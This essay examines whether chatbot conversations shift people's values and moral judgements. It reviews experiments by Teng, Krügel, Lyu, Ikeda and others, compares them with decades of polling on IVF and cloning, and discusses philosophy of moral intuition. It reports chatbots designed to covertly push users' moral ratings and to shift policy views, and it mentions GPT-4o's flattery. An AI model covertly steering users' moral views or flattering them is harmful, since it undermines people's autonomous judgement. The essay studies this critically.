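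The effect may have lasted because the students had to argue for benevolence themselves. Russo and colleagues describe a theory in which a cue that activates a value without the person noticing has a temporary effect unless it is repeated, while the effect of consciously reconsidering a value can last longer. The thinking partner seems closer to an unnoticed cue. A chatbot designed to change values could copy the 30-minute programme, so the quick fading in the 2026 experiment does not show how long the effect of a deliberate attempt would last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that moral judgements stayed shifted for two weeks after a chat designed to shift them.

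### Whether people returned to a stable baseline

Rahman and colleagues compare the shift to a compass needle that a nearby magnet briefly deflects. On this reading, a conversation can disturb people's settled priorities, but those priorities soon return. That supports the fixed-nature view, at least against the fear that an afternoon of casual chatbot use causes a lasting change in people's values.

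The return was only partial, though. One of the study's measures combines changes in all four groups of values into a single distance from where people started. In the chatbot groups, this distance was 0.36 to 0.41 just after the conversation and still 0.22 to 0.24 at the last dilemma. By then, the control group had also drifted by 0.17. The gap in personal focus closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the control group's rose by 0.11. Perhaps giving advice on three such dilemmas moves anyone somewhat towards personal focus.

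The last dilemma was also new. Someone who had discussed the job offer with Claude was now thinking about an 18-year-old and his stepfather, so the shift may have faded with time, or it may have been specific to the first dilemma. If it was specific to that dilemma, a person who returned to the job offer the next morning might still weigh it with the same shifted priorities.

Even a complete return would be weak evidence for the fixed-nature view, which is about features that all people share. The participants returned towards their own priorities, which differ between people and countries. An East German in 1985 might have returned to her earlier views just as quickly after a ten-minute chat about free markets, and still have changed them over the next twenty years.

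### Decisions made before the shift fades

A temporary shift can have lasting results if someone acts on it. The nurse accepted the post at bedtime. Her old priorities might have returned by the next morning, but she would already have a contract.

To estimate the largest effect this could have, suppose that everyone with a job offer like hers goes if their personal-focus score is above zero and stays if it is below. Assume the scores follow a bell curve with an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.84, about what the study found before the conversations. Then 32 people in 100 would go, and a shift of 0.4 points would raise that to 50. Real decisions also depend on rent, partners and many other things the questionnaire doesn't measure, so the true effect would be far smaller and might be zero. Rahman and colleagues did not score what participants advised people to do, so nobody knows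 whether the shift changed any recommendations.

If the shift fades with time, sleeping on a decision or writing down what matters before opening the chatbot should remove most of it. Neither would help much if the shift persists for the problem the person discussed.

### Whether daily use would add up

Someone who consults a chatbot every day might never fully return to their old priorities. Whether small shifts add up depends on how much of each one remains when the next conversation starts. If each conversation moves a person by 0.4 points and none of that remains the next day, the shifts don't accumulate. If a tenth remains, the lasting shift grows to about 0.04 points and then stops, because each day's fading cancels what the last conversation added. If half remains, it grows to 0.4 points, and the person would be as far from their old priorities in daily life as the participants were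 for a few minutes.

The experiment can't show which of these is closest. Its estimates of the shift remaining at the last dilemma go up to about a fifth of the original, but with 50 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a substantial remainder. The measurement also came minutes after the conversation, in the same session.

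The arithmetic holds only if every conversation has the same effect. People might get used to chatbots and shift less each time, much as the warm chatbots in the month-long British trial became less engaging. Or repetition might turn a passing emphasis into a habit of thought, as Russo and colleagues think likely when an influence is gradual and frequent. Among the experiments they reviewed, the one with the longest exposure found by far the largest changes, but it had no control group and followed four people sealed in a mock spacecraft for 180 days, which is not much like using Claude.

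Shifts could also add up through the decisions people make. People's values tend to change when their circumstances change, for example when they emigrate, go to university or become parents. If the nurse moves to Bristol because of a temporary shift, she will spend the next few years among ambitious colleagues and further from her father, and her priorities may adapt to that life even if none of the original shift survives. X's algorithm worked in a similar way when it led people to follow new accounts, which kept influencing them after the algorithm was turned off.

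Participants were also advising strangers. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people might talk longer and reveal more about a dilemma of their own, which could make the effect larger or more lasting. But people have usually thought about their own problems for weeks, which might make their priorities harder to shift.

A proper test would randomly assign people to use a chatbot for everyday decisions for several months or to do without one, then measure their values after a few days without AI. A third group could talk their decisions over with another person, to show whether any effect is specific to AI. Long-running surveys offer a cheaper but weaker check. The Dutch data end in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so they show how values changed without it. People normally become more concerned with others and with security as they age. If the shift found in this experiment accumulates with daily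 use, heavy users should change this way more slowly than others their age, although people who choose to use chatbots heavily may have differed from the start.

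## Moral objections to IVF and human cloning, and how long they lasted

Heavy chatbot users might not notice their priorities slowly shifting. Some people hope they would recognise a harmful technology by moral intuition before it had changed them much. Decades of polling on IVF (in vitro fertilisation) and reproductive cloning provide a rough test of this hope. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a woman's womb. Reproductive cloning would produce a child with almost exactly the same genes as one existing person. Most Americans favoured IVF within days of the first IVF birth, but nearly nine in ten still think it is wrong to clone a human being.

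An intuition can only check a technology if it meets three conditions:

- It survives exposure. If people stop objecting once they know someone who uses the technology, their objection may delay it but won't limit it.
- It responds to real harms and not just to novelty. Otherwise it will block good technologies as readily as bad ones.
- It leads people to act, for example by refusing to use the technology, voting to restrict it or withholding money from it.

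An objection can fade for good reason. Someone who opposes a procedure because it might injure babies should stop opposing it if the babies turn out healthy. It is worrying when an objection fades while the harm continues.

### IVF before and after the first birth

Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by IVF, in England on 25 July 1978. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe had been working on the technique for about ten years, and many experts had attacked it. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for the US government, mentions early criticism by the bioethicist Leon Kass and the theologian Paul Ramsey in leading medical journals. According to Chertman in *The Pursuit of Parenthood*, James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA,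 also denounced IVF.

Public opinion before the birth is harder to establish. Bailey's *From yuck to yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will".

Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults by telephone between 4 and 7 August 1978 (Kiefer 2003, *Gallup Brain*). Interviewers explained IVF and said that some people opposed it as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child "when otherwise it would be impossible". They then asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. In the same week, Harris asked 1,501 American women whether they approved of IVF.

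| Date | Respondents | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978 | American adults | Favour IVF, or oppose it as "not natural" | 60% | 27% |
| August 1978 | American women | Approve or disapprove | 52% | 24% |
| July 1981 | Australians | Approve or disapprove, for married couples who can't have children | 77% | Not given |
| November 2001 | Australians | The same | 86% | Not given |
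| May 2024 | American adults | Morally acceptable or morally wrong | 82% | 10% |

Gallup's wording favoured IVF, because it contrasted a vague complaint with a sympathetic couple and didn't mention the embryos that doctors discard. But support went beyond politeness towards the Browns, as 53 per cent of Gallup's respondents said they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't otherwise have one.

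Bailey concludes that revulsion quickly turned to approval once a healthy baby was born. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The 1969 and 1978 polls asked different questions, and someone can think a procedure is against God's will and still want a childless couple to have it. Opinion could also have changed at any time in the nine years between the polls. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* gives a different account, in which hostile press coverage never represented what most people thought.

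The Australian figures are better evidence of a trend, because interviewers asked the same question in 14 surveys. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, found that approval of IVF averaged 75 per cent in surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 and 86 per cent in those from October 2000 to November 2001. Opposition therefore fell further as Australians were exposed to IVF, but most had approved from the start. Acceptance also spread to uses that people had firmly rejected. Approval of lesbians using donor sperm, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1993 to 31 per cent in 2000.

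### Unnaturalness, injured babies and discarded embryos

People objected to IVF for several reasons, and not all of these objections faded. Among the women who told Harris that they disapproved, 47 per cent called it unnatural, 30 per cent gave moral or religious reasons, and others mentioned dangers. Ethicists, by contrast, wrote most often about risks to the future child. A review that the Ethics Advisory Board collected ranks twelve issues by how often they came up in the ethical literature, and naturalness was ninth.

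The worry about injury eased in response to evidence, as it should have. In 1978, 63 per cent of the women would have prohibited IVF until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects. Louise Brown and most of the IVF babies born after her were healthy, so people who had been waiting for such evidence had less reason to object.

The complaint that IVF was unnatural seems to have faded because people got used to IVF, which is a less reassuring reason. IVF is no more natural now than it was in 1978, but by 2003 more than a million IVF babies had been born worldwide. People would have grown used to it even if its unnaturalness had been a real harm.

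The objection to discarding embryos has faded much less. When Harris asked women whether doctors should be allowed to fertilise several eggs and discard all but the one they implanted, 45 per cent said yes and 40 per cent said no. Forty-six years later, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reported that 49 per cent of adults thought destroying frozen IVF embryos was morally acceptable and 43 per cent thought it was wrong. The questions differ and Harris interviewed only women, so the results are not strictly comparable. But decades of exposure to IVF don't appear to have reduced this objection much.

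IVF is no longer new, but it still involves destroying embryos. Whether this harms anyone depends on the moral status of an embryo, which polls cannot settle. Some people still object to it, which shows that exposure need not weaken a moral judgement when the thing people object to is still happening.

It has done less to restrict IVF. In the 1970s the US government stopped funding the research, but Edwards and Steptoe were working in England, and American clinics later grew without federal research money. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos counted as children under state law, and IVF providers stopped treatment for fear of liability. Within weeks, public demand for IVF led even this conservative state to pass a law protecting providers from prosecution, which allowed them to reopen.

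### Three decades of polls on cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Fox News' *America* (1997) records a poll published that March in which 5 per cent of Americans found it acceptable to use cloning to "reproduce humans" and 89 per cent did not.

Gallup has asked about cloning almost every year since 2001. According to Gallup's *America* (2012), interviewers ask people whether cloning humans is, in general, morally acceptable or morally wrong, "regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal."

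| Gallup poll | Morally acceptable | Morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | 7% | 88% |
| May 2010 | 9% | 88% |
| May 2018 | 16% | 81% |
| May 2025 | 8% | 87% |
| May 2026 | 9% | 86% |

The latest poll covered 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, according to Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026). Its result therefore can't be distinguished from the 2001 result. Acceptance peaked a few months after Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, then fell back.

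Religion also divides people less on human cloning than on IVF. Sixty-three per cent of weekly churchgoers accept IVF, compared with 91 per cent of people who rarely attend. Jones and Carroll (2001) report in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* that more than 80 per cent of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed cloning humans. In 2025, more people condemned human cloning than any other behaviour on a list of 20 except having an extramarital affair, according to Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025).

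People who think something is wrong don't always support a law against it. In the NBC News/WSJ poll *America* (1998), 58 per cent favoured an outright ban on cloning human beings and 36 per cent opposed one. In January 2003, 86 per cent told Gallup that cloning designed to result in a human birth should be illegal. The gap may have come from the wording, because many people who reject cloned babies accept cloned cells. In November 2001, 54 per cent supported cloning that would aid medical research without producing a child, so the objection seems more specific than a general fear of the word "cloning".

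### Whether cloning would have followed IVF

The simplest explanation for why objections to cloning have outlasted objections to IVF is that IVF produced children, while nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. On this view, the objection to cloning has lasted because people haven't known cloned relatives or classmates who might have changed their minds.

Some of the evidence fits. In February 2001, almost seven in ten Americans said human cloning was against God's will, as most had said of test-tube babies in 1969. People were also more accepting of cloning when they heard about someone who might benefit. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) found that 33 per cent approved of using cloning to give infertile couples more embryos for IVF, several times the share who accepted human cloning in general. In 2001, 20 per cent thought cloning was justified if it let infertile couples have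 children without adopting.

But those figures are still low for a sympathetic case. In a 1978 Harris poll, 85 per cent of women said that married couples who couldn't otherwise have children should have access to IVF. Support for cloning was even lower for other purposes. Only 10 per cent thought it justified for parents who wanted a clone of a child they had lost, and 6 per cent for creating genetically superior people.

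Animal cloning partly tests whether people come to accept a technology once it is available. Companies sell cloned pets, and breeders clone valuable livestock. In May 2001, 31 per cent of Americans considered animal cloning morally acceptable. The figure reached 40 per cent in 2018 and then fell to 27 per cent in 2026, the lowest in the series. So availability alone is not enough to make people accept a technology. The test is only partial because most people don't want a cloned dog, whereas 28 per cent of the women Harris interviewed had had trouble conceiving or had heard from a doctor that they would.

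Cloning would also offer less than IVF did. IVF and donated eggs or sperm already help many infertile couples, and an IVF child can be genetically related to both parents. A clone would have the genes of one person, who may be decades older. Among people who thought human cloning was a bad idea in 2001, 22 per cent said it interfered with individuality. The birth of a healthy clone would not remove that objection.

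If cloning had been safe and had helped many couples, people would probably have grown more accepting of its use by infertile couples, but most would probably still have found it repugnant to replace a dead child or copy an athlete. This is a guess that nobody can test without cloning children.

It is also unclear how much the objection helped prevent cloning. In one week in late 2001, Britain banned cloning to produce babies, and the US Senate failed to pass even a six-month moratorium on cloning human embryos. Neither country has had a confirmed cloned baby. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and that failure rate would deter most doctors and patients even without a law. Public disgust may also have deterred researchers by putting their careers at risk, but the polls don't show how much each of these causes mattered.

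### The wisdom of repugnance

Kass gave the best-known defence of the public's reaction in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay in *The New Republic*. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it."

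His examples include consensual incest between a father and daughter, mutilating a corpse and eating human flesh. Few people can fully explain why these are wrong, and he thought it absurd to distrust their horror for that reason. He put cloning in the same category and demanded that its supporters carry the burden of proof.

Kass also gave reasons. He argued that a woman who raised her own clone would be both mother and twin to the child, which would confuse their relationship. Cloning would also make having a child more like manufacturing a product, and parents who chose a set of genes that had already produced one life might expect the child to repeat it. These arguments can be debated like any others, and someone who rejected all of them could still ask how much weight to give the repugnance that remains.

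Critics reply that disgust has often led people to terrible moral judgments. Martha Nussbaum and others have pointed out that people have used it to justify persecuting Jews, gay people and members of lower castes. Many white Americans once felt a similar revulsion at interracial marriage. They would have said that their feeling expressed wisdom they couldn't put into words, and they couldn't have learned from the feeling itself that they were wrong.

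Kass's record is a smaller problem of the same kind, because he criticised IVF research in 1971. He could answer that wide acceptance of IVF doesn't show the critics were wrong. People who have grown used to something may no longer be able to see what is bad about it, which is the reflexivity problem again. That reply is fair, but it means we can't learn much from disgust appearing or disappearing without further evidence about harm.

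The philosopher Peter Singer makes a different objection in "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005). He discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than cases like the switch did.

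Singer argues that for most of our evolutionary history, people could only hurt each other at close range, so humans evolved a strong aversion to shoving someone to his death but not to killing him by flipping a switch. If he is right, pushing would seem morally worse to us whether or not it was. One could explain disgust at cloning in a similar way, as a misfire of feelings that evolved to keep people away from disease and inbreeding.

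Greene has since compared quick moral reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. Evolution, culture and personal experience can all train these reactions, but none has had a chance to train them on cloning. He argues that it would take a kind of miracle for an untrained reaction to be reliable. On his view, people should think hardest about unfamiliar technologies, which are the ones a moral alarm would have to catch.

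### Why reasoning still needs intuitions

Singer's argument is hard to limit. Evolution presumably also explains why people think that pain is bad and that they should look after their children. If an evolutionary explanation were enough to discredit a judgement, it would discredit these too. Singer replies that impartial concern for everyone's welfare comes from reason and has no such explanation. But his reply relies on judging that impartiality is reasonable and that it doesn't matter whether the killer uses his hands or a switch, and those judgements look a lot like intuitions.

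In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a way of using intuitions without treating any of them as final. People start from their considered judgements, which they make when they are confident and not upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and continue until the two fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

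Suppose a woman feels sure that cloning a child would be wrong. She first tries the principle that no two people should have the same genes, but identical twins do, and she sees nothing wrong with that. She then tries the principle that parents should not select a child's genes. This would rule out screening embryos for a fatal disease, which she supports, so she narrows it to choices that burden a child with someone else's plans. Finally, she considers the principle that nobody should create a child by a method likely to leave it dead or seriously ill. This fits her other beliefs and what she knows about cloned animals.

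She ends up objecting firmly to cloning as it is now and less strongly to safe cloning. Her first reaction was useful because it made her look for reasons, but it didn't decide the matter. This seems a better role for a moral intuition than either Kass or Singer gives it.

The method still can't guarantee a good result. A committed racist could start from racist judgements and reach a consistent set of beliefs. The method also depends on considered judgements, which a technology can change before anyone starts to reflect.

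### How technologies change moral judgements

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) identify six ways technology changes what people believe is right, which they group under decisions, relationships and perceptions. They take no position on whether the moral truth changes as well.

A technology can change decisions by adding options. Mechanical ventilators, for example, let doctors keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped working, which preserved organs for transplant. Doctors then had to decide whether it was ethical to keep someone on a ventilator for that purpose. Most ethicists eventually agreed that it was, preferably with the person's prior consent, and the debate produced a new definition of death, brain death.

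Technologies also make new relationships possible, as when IVF allows one woman to carry another couple's genetic child. When interviewers first described this to Australians in 1982, 32 per cent thought it should be allowed and 44 per cent did not. By 1993, Kovacs and colleagues report, pollsters were asking separately about paid and unpaid surrogacy. Support was 53 per cent for unpaid surrogacy but only 30 per cent for paid. Many people had come to accept the relationship but still objected to the payment.

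Ultrasound scans, which the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has discussed at length, are an example of technology changing perception. A scan shows a fetus as a separate figure on a screen and may reveal a disease. Without hearing any moral argument, parents can come to see the fetus as a patient and themselves as people who have to decide what to do.

Such changes can be fast. In *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs*, Jeroen Hopster and colleagues (2022) study what they call technomoral revolutions, radical moral changes in which technology plays an important part. The contraceptive pill, a familiar case, made it much easier to have sex without a pregnancy. This removed a practical reason for condemning sex before marriage, and attitudes in many countries changed within a generation. A moral rule can lose support even if nobody refutes it, because the circumstances that made it seem sensible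 have gone.

Growing acceptance can reverse, however, even for familiar practices. In 2025, 90 per cent of Americans considered birth control morally acceptable. Catholic World Report says that acceptance of birth control and of having children outside marriage dropped significantly in 2026, although most people still accepted both. This one-year decline may be temporary.

### People who oppose AI whatever the consequences

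Some people already have a moral objection to AI that resembles the objection to cloning. The main evidence is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello with Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. They analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI attracted moral language at levels comparable to vaccines and genetically modified food. The use of moral language rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

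They also surveyed people about particular uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial.

People who objected to one use of AI tended to object to others. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), their views on AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions all fitted a single underlying attitude, which suggests that opponents feel first and find their reasons afterwards.

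That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the survey alone. Someone who opposes every use because AI companies trained their models on other people's work without permission would give the same pattern of answers, and so would someone who didn't believe the promised benefits. Someone who would still oppose slavery if it proved profitable isn't reasoning badly either. In a follow-up essay in August 2026, which Inzlicht introduced on his newsletter, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that opposing AI on principle could be reasonable, and asks whether it is.

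The objection seems to affect behaviour. People whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42 per cent less, even where using it would have benefited them. The researchers recorded some of these attitudes up to 573 days before the behaviour. This makes it less likely that people came up with a moral objection to justify a habit of avoiding AI, though they may already have had that habit when they were surveyed.

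It is too early to know whether the objection will last once people are exposed to AI. People who avoid AI miss much of the exposure that might change their minds, so a committed group could keep objecting for a long time while everyone around them gets used to it. They would preserve the older standards, like the grandparents mentioned earlier.

An objection on principle has one serious weakness as a warning of harm, because it doesn't depend on consequences. If the same people oppose a legal research tool and a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to fall in love with it, their opposition is little help in telling which one does harm. But that insensitivity may also be an advantage. An objection that depends on people feeling harmed will fade if AI makes them content with the result, as GPT-4o's admirers were with its flattery, while an objection on principle would remain. The two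 kinds of objector are probably most useful together, with some people refusing to get used to a technology and others checking what it does.

AI also differs from IVF and cloning in that it can argue about its own morality with anyone who talks to it. Fertility clinics could produce healthy babies and wait for opinion to change, whereas experiments have shown chatbots changing people's moral judgements.

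Inzlicht stresses that the people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud. In this respect they are more like the 27 per cent who opposed IVF in August 1978, and did not stop it, than the nearly 90 per cent who reject human cloning.

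## Chatbot advice and moral judgement

A moral objection can limit AI only if people still hold it after arguing with AI and getting used to it. Since the end of 2022, researchers have given people moral advice or arguments from chatbots and recorded whether their judgements changed. Many judgements changed, some for at least two weeks. But none of these experiments tested judgements about AI itself, and most used trolley problems or minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative.

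### Advice about the man on the bridge

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked two weeks after its release, rewording the question slightly each time, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans. Each participant read one answer and then judged a trolley problem, either the version with a switch or the one that involves pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others read the same text attributed to a "moral advisor". The advice shifted judgements on both problems, and on the bridge problem it reversed the majority judgement.

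Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used the bridge dilemma again in May 2023 and analysed the answers of 1,269 people. This time, the researchers deleted the reasons from the advice shown to about half of them, leaving only the recommendation. The table shows how many people in each group thought it right to push the stranger.

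| Named source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with reasons, 2022 | 63% | 25% |
| ChatGPT with reasons, 2023 | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT without reasons, 2023 | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor with reasons, 2022 | 72% | 17% |
| Moral advisor with reasons, 2023 | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor without reasons, 2023 | 78% | 19% |

The small differences between bare and reasoned advice could all have arisen by chance.

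These results are out of date as a description of ChatGPT, but they are still informative about how people treat advice from a machine. Both experiments used answers from December 2022, and according to the 2025 paper, ChatGPT had since learned to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took a side.

The effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. In 2022, only 767 of the 1,851 participants could correctly recall afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, and the researchers excluded everyone else. They had committed to this rule in advance, and it makes sense to exclude people who weren't paying attention. But someone who was sure that pushing was wrong might have misremembered the advice as agreeing with them. Excluding such people would make the sample look more obedient than the public is.

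### Why bare advice worked

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice on a dilemma because choosing is unpleasant and any advice offers a way out, and that they find their reasons afterwards. Among those who had followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its source lower for moral authority than the others did. Yet they rated the advice itself as more plausible, at 4.31 out of 6 compared with 3.79, although the words were identical. Perhaps they could not justify deferring to a chatbot, so they told themselves that its argument was good. Or they may have expected less of a chatbot in 2023 and been pleasantly surprised.

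The result shows that a chatbot may not need a good argument, or any argument, to overcome people's reluctance to kill one person to save five, which psychologists have treated as one of the more stubborn moral intuitions. Reasons may still matter, because the trolley problem itself states the main considerations (five people will die, and saving them means killing someone), so readers have them in mind even when the advice omits them. It is also reasonable to give some weight to another opinion when undecided. And the test was an easy one for the chatbot, because people only had to tick a box about an imaginary stranger.

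### Five minutes about a minor wrong

Teng and colleagues tested more ordinary cases. Their 53 participants, mostly University of Hong Kong students in their early twenties, judged eight events. These included a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, a judge taking a case in which the defendant is a friend, and a man loudly telling his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each event was, from 1 to 9, and then rated how much punishment the person deserved.

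After each rating, participants spent five minutes speaking to a chatbot that replied in text. For four of the events, the chatbot discussed what had happened and tried to change the rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm or neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The researchers had told it to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four events, a second chatbot discussed harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

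Participants rated each event again after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later. Only 26 of the 47 had given a rating that led the chatbot to argue for strictness, so the table shows the averages for those 26 as well as for the whole group.

| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
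| Argued for leniency | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Discussed something else | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values in both directions, that the effect strengthened over two weeks, and that people were unaware of it. "Values" is too strong a word, because the participants judged particular acts and the study did not measure the broad goals behind their judgements.

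The evidence does not support the claim about strengthening either. The average ratings moved slightly further after the conversation, but the last rating never differed significantly from the one before it. The paper bases its claim on effect sizes, which rise from 1.58 to 2.27 for the stricter judgements. Dividing the change in the average by the typical spread of the ratings instead gives an effect of about 0.95 at both times.

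Punishment ratings followed no clear pattern. When the chatbot argued for strictness, participants wanted significantly more punishment two weeks later, but not straight after the conversation. When it argued for leniency, the punishment they wanted did not change significantly at any point. Someone can therefore come to see an act as less wrong and still want the same punishment for it. This matters if moral judgements are supposed to limit a technology by leading people to act.

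### Whether the ratings would have drifted anyway

The most serious problem is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. A student who usually rates the teacher with the ruler at around 6, but today says 8, will probably give a lower rating next time, whoever she talks to in between. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. This is called regression to the mean, and in this experiment it would look just like persuasion.

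The neutral chatbot should have controlled for drift towards the middle, but its average of about 5.4 combines high and low ratings. If the high ones fell and the low ones rose, the changes would cancel out and the average would stay the same. The paper's overall measure of persuasion has the same weakness. When the chatbot was arguing, every move in its direction counted as a gain, including drift towards the middle, whereas in the neutral condition falls and rises cancelled out.

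Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the ratings in the neutral condition, where participants talked about cats, into those above and below 5. Neither group changed significantly just after the conversation, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. The AI might still not be the cause. Participants in the neutral condition hadn't spent five minutes thinking about the event, and more thought alone might have moderated an extreme rating.

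The split does not establish that the effect lasted two weeks. Between the second rating and the third, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion persisted, but the gap between the two conditions was also shrinking. In a hypothetical example, ratings in the chatbot condition go from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8, while similar ratings in the neutral condition go from 7.5 to 7.5 and then 7.0. The lasting effect would be 0.2 points, although ratings in the chatbot condition had fallen by 0.7.

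Measuring the lasting effect would require comparing how far each group moved from its first rating to its last, but the paper does not report that comparison for the split groups. The low ratings are also hard to interpret, because very few people gave them and the low ratings in the neutral condition rose over the two weeks too, though not significantly. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a short conversation changes what people say straight afterwards, but weak evidence that the change lasts.

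### Chatbots that follow a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning participants to one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. Any drift should therefore have affected both groups equally. One chatbot argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break moral rules, even when they lead to good results. The other argued from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall effect on people's well-being.

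The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they judged each one again after discussing it with their chatbot, and two weeks after that they judged them all alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do a great deal of good, while in the other half a similar act would do little good and is therefore wrong under both theories. Comparing a person's judgements across the two halves gives a separate score for each way of thinking.

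Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 9 of the 10 cases where it does little good, and in 5 of the 10 where it does a lot. The utilitarian score is 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4, which measures how much outcomes sway this person. The deontological score is 0.5 divided by (1 minus 0.4), or about 0.83, which estimates how often the person rejects harm when outcomes don't decide their answer. The published scores are rescaled so that the average across the study is about zero.

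| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory and barely changed the other. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on each score. Two weeks later, 58 per cent of the gap in deontological scores and 82 per cent of the gap in utilitarian scores remained.

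This is the best evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements for more than a few hours. It contradicts Teng and colleagues' claim that such effects grow with time, since both gaps shrank. The shift in value priorities, by contrast, faded within a single session, but the chatbots in that experiment were not trying to persuade anyone.

Lyu and colleagues say the participants internalised the arguments. They may have, but everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas all three times, so some people may have remembered their earlier decisions. Judging new dilemmas at the end would have shown whether they had adopted a way of thinking or only a set of answers.

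A second experiment, with 274 Americans, came closer to testing this. It included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The two chatbots again shifted people towards their own theories, by 0.77 and 0.67 standard deviations. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and a ban on most private gun ownership. The researchers report that the deontological chatbot reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 by making them more deontological. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

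If this is right, a chatbot could influence votes without ever mentioning politics. But the figures are for an indirect effect, which the researchers estimated by combining how much the chatbot raised people's deontological scores with how strongly those scores correlated with opposition to each policy. For abortion rights, this method gives a fall in support of about half a point on a seven-point scale. It assumes that raising someone's score has the same effect as having had a high score all along. The paper's main text does not report whether people who talked to the deontological chatbot ended up less supportive of these policies than people who talked to nobody.

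### Judgements that held

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) gave Japanese adults advice written by GPT-4 on two trolley problems, with about 110 people in each condition. An earlier survey of 111 people who received no advice provided a baseline, which Krügel and colleagues had lacked. The advice shifted judgements about using a switch to divert the trolley. It made no detectable difference to judgements about pushing someone off a bridge to stop the trolley, whether the researcher attributed it to ChatGPT or to an expert on morality.

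Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. If so, repugnance might act as a check on chatbots' influence, but the American experiments found large effects on the same problem. Part of the difference may arise because those experiments discarded people who couldn't recall the advice, which Ikeda does not describe doing. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since Ikeda's survey did find an effect on the switch problem.

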